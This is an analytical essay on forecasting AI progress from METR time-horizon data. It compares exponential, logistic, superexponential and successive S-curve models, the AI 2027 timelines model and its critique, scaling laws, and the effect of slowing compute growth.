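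METR had already published a longer horizon on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before Ge and colleagues posted their paper, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public page at 4 hours 49 minutes. That estimate alone did not refute the curve, because its confidence interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes. But on 20 February 2026, 11 days after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After correcting its regularization mistake in early March, METR put this model's horizon at about 12 hours. Even the lower end of the interval that Cotra gives, 5.3 hours, is above the fitted ceiling.

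One possible objection is that METR had meanwhile changed its task suite from TH1.0 to TH1.1, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the ceiling rose by the same proportion, it would be at most 5.7 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6 but less than half its central estimate. By November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours, seven to nine times the original ceiling. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among S-curves that forecasters had announced too early.

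These results refute a ceiling of three to four hours, but they don't rule out a higher one. The paper's more modest claim, that METR's data are compatible with an eventual plateau, follows from the algebra of the logistic curve and is still correct. For the same reason, the researchers should have been wary of dating the inflection point to a single day without giving an interval. They also fitted a second model that combines separate S-curves for base models and reasoning, so the rule that a single logistic can only slow down doesn't apply to it.

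### Four curves with the same past

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared the curves more evenly by fitting all of them in the same way to the same data, the individual successes and failures in TH1.1. As in one of Nguyen and Fithian's models, each task has its own difficulty, but here the average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The ability of AIs follows one of four curves over time:

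- a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially
- a quadratic, which makes it grow superexponentially
- a power law, which can bend either way
- a saturating S-curve, with a ceiling on ability.

All four curves fitted the data about equally well. Moss scored them by how well they predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points. Their forecasts were much further apart. The table gives Moss's average dates for two thresholds, with 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. The AI Futures Project has used 125 years as the horizon at which AI could take over coding.

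| Curve for ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

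The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for the nearer threshold and more than two and a half years apart for the further one. Moss points out that the intervals are also too narrow, because the model treats uncertain human times as exactly known. An interval from any one of these curves leaves out the uncertainty about which curve is right, which is as important as the interval itself for distant targets.

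Moss's saturating curve has a ceiling on ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas the curve Ge and colleagues fitted has a ceiling on hours. An S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so a straight stretch on a logarithmic plot could be the middle of an S-curve in ability. The measurements that ruled out a ceiling of three to four hours do not rule out such a curve. But its forecast of "almost never" depends heavily on its assumed shape and on Moss's priors, the assumptions a Bayesian analyst makes before seeing the data. Moss says that priors determine which of these forecasts to believe.

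Priors played an especially clear role in a fifth curve that Moss tried, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitting the curve barely moved the estimated date from the range Moss had assumed beforehand, because METR's results contained almost no information about it.

Moss does conclude, however, that the data do not support slower than exponential growth, at least in this model. The power law could have bent downwards, but the fitted curve bends upwards. If the horizon keeps growing exponentially, Moss estimates that it will double every 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1.

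In the comments, a METR researcher objected that the analysis left out the oldest models. METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher expected most of the curves to fit that longer series badly, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best.

Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data from TH1.0 and TH1.1. The scores moved closer together, differing by at most about three points, so adding the older models did not show which curve fit best. It also introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. METR (2026) similarly found the combined trend slightly less straight than the original.

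Moss still thinks it is reasonable, and probably preferable, to start at the kink. A kink can also make progress look superexponential, because a smooth accelerating curve fits a shift from one straight line to a steeper one better than a single line does. But that curve would keep getting steeper in the future, unlike the second line. Epoch AI's comparison of curves could not settle which pattern is right either.

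### A curve that becomes infinite

METR compared three curves on its data up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 includes a more flexible curve that also becomes infinite at a finite date.

The model forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times faster and more cheaply than a person. In its simpler version, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic extrapolate METR's 80% time horizon. They give exponential and superexponential growth a probability of roughly 40% each. Their superexponential curve starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

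The doubling times are then 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. They form a geometric series with a finite sum:

4.5 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. Before then, it follows

h(t) = 15 minutes · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where t is in months and the exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. This is a hyperbola raised to a power, so METR's result against a simple hyperbola does not count directly against it.

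In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a critique of the model. One complaint was that the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes, but these would take only 44 months, and the horizon would become infinite a month later. When someone ran the model with that starting value, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

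The physicist accepted that a faster-than-exponential curve might be a usable approximation over a short period, but found the reasons for choosing it weak. One reason was that longer tasks may demand fewer new skills, so that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the model implies that going from a week to a year is about half as hard as going from an hour to a week. The physicist doubted this, partly because an amateur can do many week-long jobs by following tutorials, while a year-long job takes years of experience. Neither side had measurements of the difference.

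The forecasters also cited the faster progress of 2024 and 2025, but a single steeper exponential would explain that too. Their third argument was that a superhuman AI would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic had doubts about this argument. METR grades AIs on whether they succeed, not on whether they beat people, and people also succeed less often on longer tasks, so a superhuman AI could still have a finite horizon.

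A physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's time-horizon data to show how little the data constrain the choice. In the first, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the one before, while the second accelerated more gently. Both curves had three adjustable parameters and fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

The model also includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The loop applies to every curve, so even the "exponential" version is superexponential. When the physicist applied the loop to past years, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

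Another part of the model used an S-curve, for scores on RE-Bench, and it also had an identification problem. The forecasters could not estimate the ceiling from the data, so they set it at 2.0, above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. They reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference, but all of these are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached the best human's score. When the physicist estimated the ceiling from the data, it came out close to the scores that AI models had already reached, but neither this ceiling nor the forecasters' deserves much confidence.

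Lifland and his *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and paid the physicist a $500 bounty for finding them. They stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median date, then added that it plausibly would. They asked the physicist for a better model. The physicist declined to propose one and argued for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

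Lifland's revised model treats the 10% reduction as uncertain and allows superexponential growth to begin later. It assigns about a 90% chance that growth eventually becomes superexponential, but the median date in Lifland's preferred version moved later, to 2030. The revision removed the false precision of a fixed 10% but added no evidence that growth is superexponential.

### How the accelerating curve has done since

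The graph of an accelerating 80% horizon published with *AI 2027* was too optimistic about 2025. It showed a horizon of four hours by the end of the year, but in August METR measured 25 minutes for GPT-5. A commenter under tdo's post called this strong evidence against the graph and could not see how another model would close the gap in time. None did, and METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was about 42 minutes, roughly a sixth of the four hours.

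However, Lifland had confirmed to the physicist that the graph did not come from the timelines model and was meant only to give a rough sense of it. The model's own superexponential curve did much better. The table shows that curve from the start of April 2025, without the research feedback, alongside an exponential with the same starting point and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Date | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter | 80% horizon from METR's data |
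|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50 minutes | 52 minutes | 42 minutes (Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 71 minutes | 80 minutes | Just over an hour (Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 5 hours | 11 hours | Perhaps 4.5 to 7 hours |
| November 2027 | 33 hours | 720 hours | – |

The November 2026 entry in the last column is inferred by dividing the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues found at 50% success by four to six, the ratio between the two horizons in METR's original paper. The ratio for Opus 4.6 was about ten, and using that instead would give less than three hours, which would favour the exponential.

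The levels of these 80% horizons are also uncertain. For what was probably Opus 4.5, Moss's model gives about 110 minutes if "80%" refers to a task of average difficulty for its length, but only about five minutes if it refers to a randomly chosen task of that length. The second figure is lower because a few very hard tasks pull down the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR used the random-task definition in a separate model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. Anyone comparing a forecast with an 80% horizon therefore needs to know which definition the forecaster had in mind.

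Naam instead makes the comparison by converting ECI scores into 80% horizons. By Naam's ratios, the *AI 2027* scenario's horizons are about three times as long as those estimated for the same models. The gap may be larger, because the conversion seems to overstate the models' horizons. It gives leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, nearly the same as the 50% horizon METR measured for the best public models two months later, and an 80% horizon should be several times shorter than a 50% one. If Naam is also right that both sets of numbers are far above the horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google, neither curve describes that work, whichever fits the benchmark better.

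The speed of recent growth does not show which curve is right either. The model's superexponential curve has an average doubling time of 3.6 months from April 2025 to November 2026, which matches METR's November estimate, but an exponential with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would produce the same growth over that period.

The two curves diverge quickly after that. In the year to November 2027, the superexponential curve doubles about every two months and grows 67-fold, while a constant doubling time of 3.6 months gives tenfold growth. A difference that large would normally be easy to see even with METR's error bars, but it would appear at horizons of hundreds of hours, and in May 2026 METR was already warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its tasks have become harder since, but METR will need tasks that take people weeks or months, and reliable estimates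 of how long they take, to tell these curves apart.

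## Whether successive S-curves keep the line straight

A single S-curve in hours cannot reproduce the speed-up in time horizons since 2024, but a series of S-curves can. On this account, each method of improving AI eventually runs into diminishing returns, but a new one takes over soon enough that the envelope, the curve along the tops of the separate S-curves, stays exponential. Defenders of the straight line can then accept most of what sceptics say about ceilings, as long as new methods keep arriving.

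### Foster, Kurzweil and Modis

Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularised the idea of successive S-curves in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort companies had put into it. Early effort yields little, then returns rise, and they shrink again as the technology nears a physical limit. To go further, companies have to switch to a technology with a higher limit, as tyre makers did when they moved from cotton cord to rayon, nylon and then polyester. Foster's horizontal axis shows effort, not time, so dating the curves also requires knowing how much companies spend and when somebody finds the next technology.

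In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) based a forecast on successive S-curves. He defined a paradigm as an approach to solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. He argued that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but the tools it produces help people develop the next one, so overall growth continues. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century and counted five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

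In Kurzweil's data, the envelope of these five curved upward on a logarithmic scale, which is evidence against both a plateau and a straight line. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. He attributed the acceleration to spending on computing, which also grew exponentially. With constant spending, his model gives an ordinary exponential.

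Kurzweil's formula for the century's data can be checked against what followed:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The prediction implies 2.2-fold growth a year for 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1.49-fold growth a year for AI chips, which is about half as steep on a logarithmic plot. The two measures are not identical, but the comparison suggests that exponential growth continued without the predicted acceleration.

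A feedback loop like Kurzweil's gives no particular reason to expect a straight line. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses a standard model in which a technology A grows at the rate k·A^r. Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1. If r is lower, growth is slower than exponential, and if r is higher, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists therefore call the exponential case a "knife-edge solution".

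The physicist Theodore Modis thinks the envelope is itself an S-curve. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Modis's early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's later book on the subject, and their long dispute is almost entirely about whether human progress is exponential or at the midpoint of an S-curve. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis fitted both curves to 27 historical milestones. The S-curve reached its midpoint in about 1990, so the pace of change should have been falling since then. Modis calculated elsewhere that the exponential would require more milestones in 2025 than in the whole 20th century.

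The result of that test depends on what counts as a milestone. Modis also calculates each milestone's complexity from the time until the next one, so adding or removing an event changes the data. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Modis argues more generally that every real exponential is part of some S-curve. At the "knee", where growth begins to look explosive, the curve has reached at most about 13% of its ceiling, which leaves roughly eightfold growth. But an exponential has no inherent knee, because the point where it seems to shoot upwards depends on the scale of the axis. Even if Modis is right that all growth ends, the argument does not establish when it will end.

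### What a straight envelope requires

The envelope is straight if each new ceiling is a constant multiple of the last and new methods arrive at even intervals. If each ceiling is R times the one before and a new method arrives every T years, the slope on a logarithmic plot is

slope = (log R) / T

If a new S-curve arrives every three years with a ceiling ten times higher than the last, growth is tenfold every three years. If new curves arrive every 4.5 years instead, the slope falls by a third, from 0.33 to 0.22 powers of ten a year. The table compares this with other combinations.

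| Each ceiling relative to the last | Years between methods | Doubling time | Growth in nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 10.8 months | 1,000-fold |
| 10 times | 4.5 | 16.3 months | 100-fold |
| 5 times | 3 | 15.5 months | 125-fold |
| 4.6 times | 2 | 10.9 months | About 1,000-fold |

The last row shows that smaller advances can sustain the same slope if they come more often. Irregular steps and gaps can also average out over a long period, though they make the path less straight. To keep up METR's recent pace of about tenfold a year in this way, a new method with a tenfold higher ceiling would have to arrive every year, or one with a thousandfold higher ceiling every three years.

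The shift from one method to the next may not be visible on the plot. Suppose the ceilings of successive methods rise tenfold every three years, and each method takes about a year and a half to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If performance is the sum of these S-curves, it never deviates from a straight line by more than about 40%. METR's usual error bars would hide deviations that small.

They would also hide the absence of a successor for some time. In the same example, a year and a half after the newest method passes its midpoint, the next one contributes only 9% of total performance, so the curve would look nearly the same without it. A year later, the curve without it would be lower by a factor of 2.6. A straight line up to the present is therefore weak evidence that the next method is on its way.

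### How technologies have replaced one another

Clayton Christensen, who studied the disk-drive industry, found the textbook sequence of S-curves too simple. The first of his two 1992 papers reported that the same component technology levelled off at different points in different firms. Some firms apparently stopped improving a technology because they expected it to mature, which helped cause the plateau they expected. A slowdown at one company may therefore not mean that a method has reached its limit.

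Christensen's second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), found that new entrants had an advantage in introducing new architectures, meaning how components fit together, but not new components. Smaller disk drives, for example, stored less than the drives they later displaced, and their first buyers were makers of smaller computers, who cared more about size. They would have looked like a step backwards on a plot of capacity alone. A new AI method could likewise bring improvements that don't show up at first on a plot of time horizons.

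Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the shape of the individual curves in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). In 14 technologies, they mostly found irregular steps instead of S-curves, with long periods of no improvement followed by sudden jumps. The performance curves of rival technologies also crossed more than once, or never. For instance, liquid-crystal displays overtook cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996, but cathode-ray tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001.

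With two colleagues, they then built a forecasting model on this pattern in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012). The model estimated how large a technology's next improvement would be and how long it would take to arrive. They tested it on 25 technologies, from light bulbs to wireless data transfer, by withholding the last five years of data. Without extra information about the technologies, their model had a median error of 0.20, compared with 0.27 for a logistic curve and 0.45 for an exponential. A forecast of no change had a median error of 0.24, lower than either smooth curve.

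The result for no change applies more to slow technologies than to AI. Incandescent bulbs went almost 20 years between improvements on average, whereas AI time horizons have doubled several times in two years. The more relevant finding is that the long-run growth rate equals the average size of a step, in logarithms, divided by the average wait between steps. For magnetic storage, the average step was 0.35 and the average wait was 1.25 years, which gives a growth rate of 0.28 a year and a doubling time of about two and a half years. This is the same formula as for the envelope, applied to improvements within one technology.

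Sood and colleagues also found some support for Kurzweil, because more recent technologies tended to improve faster. But almost all of them improved much more slowly than Moore's law would imply, and growth rates varied widely even within a single market. Their data give little reason to assume that future steps and waits will produce the same slope as past ones.

### A model with two methods

Ge, Bastani and Bastani applied the idea of successive S-curves to AI. Besides the simple S-curve discussed earlier, they fitted a model in which two abilities multiply:

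horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, and from further training that does not teach reasoning. Reasoning ability comes from the extra training that reasoning models get, and is zero for other models. Each ability follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning adds a lot to a strong base model but little to a weak one.

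They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which any number of identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point. Between the first and last inflection points it keeps growing, but more slowly as successive components level off. After the last, it is already at a quarter of its ceiling or more, so it can grow at most fourfold.

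On a logarithmic plot, the line bends downwards well before the last inflection point, although Ge and colleagues describe growth as exponential until then. If two components start at the same growth rate, the slope roughly halves after the first inflection point and falls to about 0 after the second. The line stays straight only if a new component starts growing whenever an old one stops. This is the same condition as before, except that R is now the factor by which each new method multiplies capability.

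When the researchers fitted the model to METR's data, they estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, but gave no uncertainty interval for either date. The reasoning date was almost seven months after the newest AI model in the data, and they had only about 14 months of reasoning models from which to estimate it. Each component therefore has the same problem as a single S-curve fitted to early data.

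Their projection stayed close to METR's original line until early July 2026, when that line reached between four and five hours. In June the reasoning curve was, by definition, at half its ceiling, and the base curve was past half of its own. The combined ceiling could therefore be at most four times the projected horizon, or under 20 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours, though measured on newer tasks, exceeds that limit, so the fitted curves were too low unless a third method had emerged by then.

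Ge and colleagues conclude only that progress will level off "unless significant breakthroughs happen", and they leave it to others to judge whether any will. If a third component multiplies horizons by ten, the theorem still holds, but the plateau is ten times higher and begins after the third inflection point. The model can therefore be used to defend the exponential or to predict a plateau, depending on whether one expects another breakthrough. Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. They find this reasonable, since breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but see no guarantee.

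The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* concluded too quickly that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had debunked the paper. Those models were strong evidence against the paper's dates, but its claim about what happens when breakthroughs stop can't be tested until they stop.

### From pretraining to reasoning, and after

Capability measures clearly show one changeover in AI so far. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and developers then expanded the reinforcement learning behind it. Epoch AI found a much steeper slope for reasoning models. The slope should have stayed about the same if reasoning had merely taken over as pretraining levelled off.

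It is also unclear whether the old method had stopped producing gains. Ge and colleagues attribute a plateau in base ability to the prohibitive cost of further scaling. But in Epoch AI's best-fitting description, models without reasoning follow their own rising straight line, and training compute kept growing fast at least until mid-2025. The evidence is at least as consistent with a new method adding to an old one that still worked as with a new method replacing the old one.

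The essay *METR Time Horizons*, whose author expected growth to slow once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly, also lists developments that might instead speed it up:

- better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools through which a model acts
- continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its initial training
- AI that is useful enough to speed up research inside AI companies.

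The third differs from the others because it could shorten the wait for every later method, rather than being a method with its own ceiling. In the earlier example, cutting the gap between methods from three years to two, with ceilings still rising tenfold, makes the slope 50% steeper. The author thought that models with six-month time horizons might double the speed of research and development, and that the current trend would produce them in early 2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that a substantial speed-up may have begun earlier, at least at that company.

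Since growth had not slowed by November 2026, reinforcement learning may have had more room for improvement than the author expected, or one of the other developments may already have been driving some of the growth. A plot of horizons against release dates cannot distinguish between these explanations. Developers could test otherwise identical models with and without each method, but outsiders rarely see such comparisons.

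### Whether "paradigm" can save any line

A defender who can decide afterwards what counts as a new paradigm can explain any outcome, by attributing continued growth to a new paradigm and a stall to the next one being late. Moore's law has had a similar problem. Sood and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that the name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on a logarithmic plot. They warn that the law is easy to fit in hindsight, since people also use it with different doubling times.

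The number of paradigms in AI is just as flexible. If the list is deep learning in 2012, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, the gaps are five and seven years. If it includes only pretraining and reasoning, there is a single changeover, which is too few to estimate how regular the gaps are. If it includes every useful training technique, there can be a new paradigm every year. The date by which the next method is due therefore depends on what is counted.

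Kurzweil did make predictions that could fail. The 2001 essay predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would be the sixth paradigm. Manufacturers went on shrinking transistors after 2019. They now stack memory chips in layers, as Kurzweil expected, but much of the growth in AI computing has come from chips that do more calculations in parallel and at lower precision. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep improving exponentially, but three-dimensional circuits explain only part of the improvement. Kurzweil had also listed nanotubes and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing as candidates, and such a long list makes it easier to claim success later. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* complains that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to falsify.

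Modis (2005), in *The Singularity Myth*, faulted Kurzweil for lacking precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty, but Modis's own S-curves are open to a similar complaint. *Making AI Inevitable* objects that Modis treats S-curves as a "natural" pattern and so groups very different processes together. If any exponential counts as the early part of some S-curve, continued growth can never refute the claim, because the analyst can always raise the curve's ceiling.

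Aschenbrenner partly anticipated the move to reasoning models. In *Situational Awareness*, published three months before o1-preview, he named training models to think for longer before answering as a likely source of large gains. This was one of several candidates he listed, but it was specific enough that it could have been proved wrong. It is therefore better evidence for the defence than a list of paradigms compiled after the line has held.

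A similar prediction about the next method would need a rule for deciding which models use it, an expected gain on a fixed set of tasks, and a deadline. For example, a forecaster could predict that by the end of 2027 models with continual learning will have time horizons at least ten times as long as those of otherwise similar models without it. If such models appeared on time but their time horizons were only twice as long, the prediction would have failed, even if another technique had kept the overall trend straight.

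Forecasters who cannot say which method will come next could instead predict how often new methods will arrive. They would decide in advance how large a gain counts as a new method, estimate the gaps between methods from past cases, and publish a range for the next gap. They would also have to say how long a stall would count against their forecast. If capability rises in tenfold steps every three years, an 18-month delay leaves it at about a third of the level on the original line, a shortfall large enough to detect despite METR's usual error bars.

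## What happens to the line if inputs stop growing exponentially

Every method of improving AI so far has come with rapid growth in inputs: compute, money, data and research labour. Suppose capability depends on the logarithm of those inputs, so that each doubling of them adds the same amount. With C for capability and X for the inputs,

C = a + b·ln X

where a sets the level and b the size of the gain. If the inputs grow at a constant rate g, then X = X₀·e^(gt), and substituting this gives

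C = (a + b·ln X₀) + b·g·t

Capability then rises in a straight line with slope b·g. Halving g halves the slope, even though each doubling of the inputs still adds as much capability as before.

The same reasoning applies to time horizons. If the horizon is proportional to X^k, its logarithm rises at the rate k·g, and its doubling time is the inputs' doubling time divided by k. Training compute has been doubling about every 5.2 months and the horizon about every 3.6 months. If compute were the only input, k would be 5.2/3.6, or 1.44.

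The date appears in these equations only because X depends on it. As long as inputs grow exponentially, ln X rises linearly with time, so a plot against time is also a plot against ln X. Each year on the horizontal axis then represents a fivefold increase in compute. If growth slows, a year represents a smaller increase, and a forecaster who keeps the old slope will overestimate progress.

The table shows how much this could matter, with compute as the only input and k fixed at 1.44. In the last row, developers stop raising their budgets and gain only from cheaper computation.

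| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | From 27 to 167 hours | From 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 2.2-fold (half the growth rate) | 7.2 months | 19 months | 45 months |
| 1.49-fold (constant budget) | 14.5 months | 38 months | 90 months |

If inputs keep growing exponentially but at a slower rate, the line bends once and then keeps rising at a gentler slope. If developers instead added the same amount of compute every year, inputs would no longer grow exponentially, and capability would rise with the logarithm of time. The line would keep flattening without ever reaching a ceiling.

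### Why each gain in loss takes multiplied compute

The main evidence for a logarithmic relationship comes from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's pretraining loss depends on the resources used to train it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. As Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, it falls predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute. The relationship is a power law, which forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

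L = A·X^(−α)

In the scaling law L = AX^(−α), L is the loss, X is the compute, and A and α are constants. The philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That corresponds to an α of 0.05, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2²⁰, or about a million. With this exponent, doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and ten times as much compute lowers it by 11%.

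Exponential growth in compute turns these small gains into a steady trend. At fivefold growth a year, developers multiply compute by a million in 8.6 years, but at 1.49-fold growth it would take them about 35. Ord notes that developers have already achieved the first millionfold increase and got the halving. Another halving would take another millionfold increase, and Ord thinks a third would probably be out of reach.

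Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) begins by contrasting this poor rate of return with the impressive models that scaling produced. Part of the explanation is that loss does not measure usefulness. A model whose loss is 11% lower may complete tasks that the earlier model always failed, just as a small gain in ability can greatly extend a time horizon. Ord's argument is therefore weak evidence that further gains will be unimpressive, but much better evidence that they will be expensive, because the power law requires multiplying compute whichever measure of capability is plotted.

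### The research effort behind Moore's law

Returns to research labour can follow the same pattern. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared progress in computer chips with the number of researchers working on them. Doubling chip density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Moore's law trend line stayed nearly straight while the output of each researcher fell.

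Sceptics can use this result to argue that Moore's law depended on companies hiring more and more researchers. Defenders can reply that anyone who rejected Moore's law in the 1970s because returns were diminishing would have been wrong for decades. To predict a slowdown, a forecaster also needs a reason to think that inputs will stop growing fast enough to offset the diminishing returns.

Economists often describe such research with the equation

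dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the level of technology, E is research effort, and β and λ are positive constants. The larger β is, the harder further improvement becomes as technology advances. With constant effort, A grows in proportion to t^(1/β), so its percentage growth keeps falling. If effort grows at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Exponential progress in this model requires exponentially growing effort.

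### A forecast with slower compute growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) applied this equation to METR's trend. They assumed that a time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves according to the research equation, with the compute that developers spend on experiments as the only form of effort. The model omits research labour, so it rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone.

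For OpenAI, the horizon and total research compute had both grown at roughly constant rates from the late 2010s to 2025. In the model, this implies that one growth rate is a fixed multiple of the other:

horizon growth = c · compute growth

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon. Efficiency gains do not soften the blow, because experiments run on compute too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested how compute affects horizon by comparing models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The algorithms within a family are nearly the same, so differences in horizon should come mostly from compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for how the developers had balanced model size and data. The slope was about 0.45,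 so ten times as much compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long.

This gain is smaller than the one in the long-run trend, which reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. The fit also levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the fit decisive.

For their forecast they took OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. The resulting delays increase with the difficulty of the target:

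- A one-week horizon at 50% success arrives two years later than on the straight line.
- A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- A one-month horizon at 80% success arrives seven years later.

A slowdown delays easier targets less because more of the progress towards them happens before it begins. If the slope halves at some date, a target that the old line would have reached one year after that date is reached one year late, and a target that it would have reached six years after that date is reached six years late.

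In one variant, the researchers let the returns to compute decline, as the levelling-off among large models suggested, and the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. A second variant, which added human research labour, changed the result much less. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

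The forecast's dates are outdated because it used the old seven-month doubling time as its baseline. Horizons have since grown about twice as fast on a log scale, but compute growth has not accelerated to match, so c was not constant. *METR Time Horizons* interprets the speed-up as a sign that capability depends less on compute than people had believed, since reinforcement learning improved models while using a small part of the training budget.

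However, an input can grow faster than the total only while its share is rising. Suppose reinforcement learning went from 1% of training compute to 50% in two years. Its annual growth factor would be about seven times that of total training compute, but its share could then double only once more. A fixed c is wrong while the share is rising like this, but may be a better approximation afterwards.

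### Whether agents become too expensive to run

Ord has also argued that the cost of running AI agents, as distinct from training them, is rising exponentially, and that some models' hourly costs are now close to those of human workers. METR's plot doesn't show this cost, so the horizon could in principle stay on trend while the newest models become too expensive for anyone to use on long tasks.

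The relevant quantity is the hourly cost, meaning the cost of an attempt divided by the time a person would need for the task. If the cost and the time both double every 3.6 months, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost doubles every three months while the time still doubles every 3.6, the hourly cost doubles about every 18 months. A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes this comparison of doubling times as the test of Ord's concern. A rising cost per attempt proves little by itself, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them.

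*METR Time Horizons* concludes that if extra computing at run time has been the main cause of recent gains, growth should soon return to its rate before 2024. Redwood Research disputes the premise. Even if Ord is right about the newest models, falling prices might make the problem temporary. If the price of a given capability fell tenfold a year, an agent that cost ten times a person's wage would cost the same as the person a year later. Forecasts of what AI can do and of what employers will pay for could therefore have the same slope but different dates.

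### How far efficiency can replace compute

The usual reply to worries about a compute slowdown is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months, so efficiency grows about three- to fourfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues inferred a similar rate of 3.5-fold a year from time horizons, but their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

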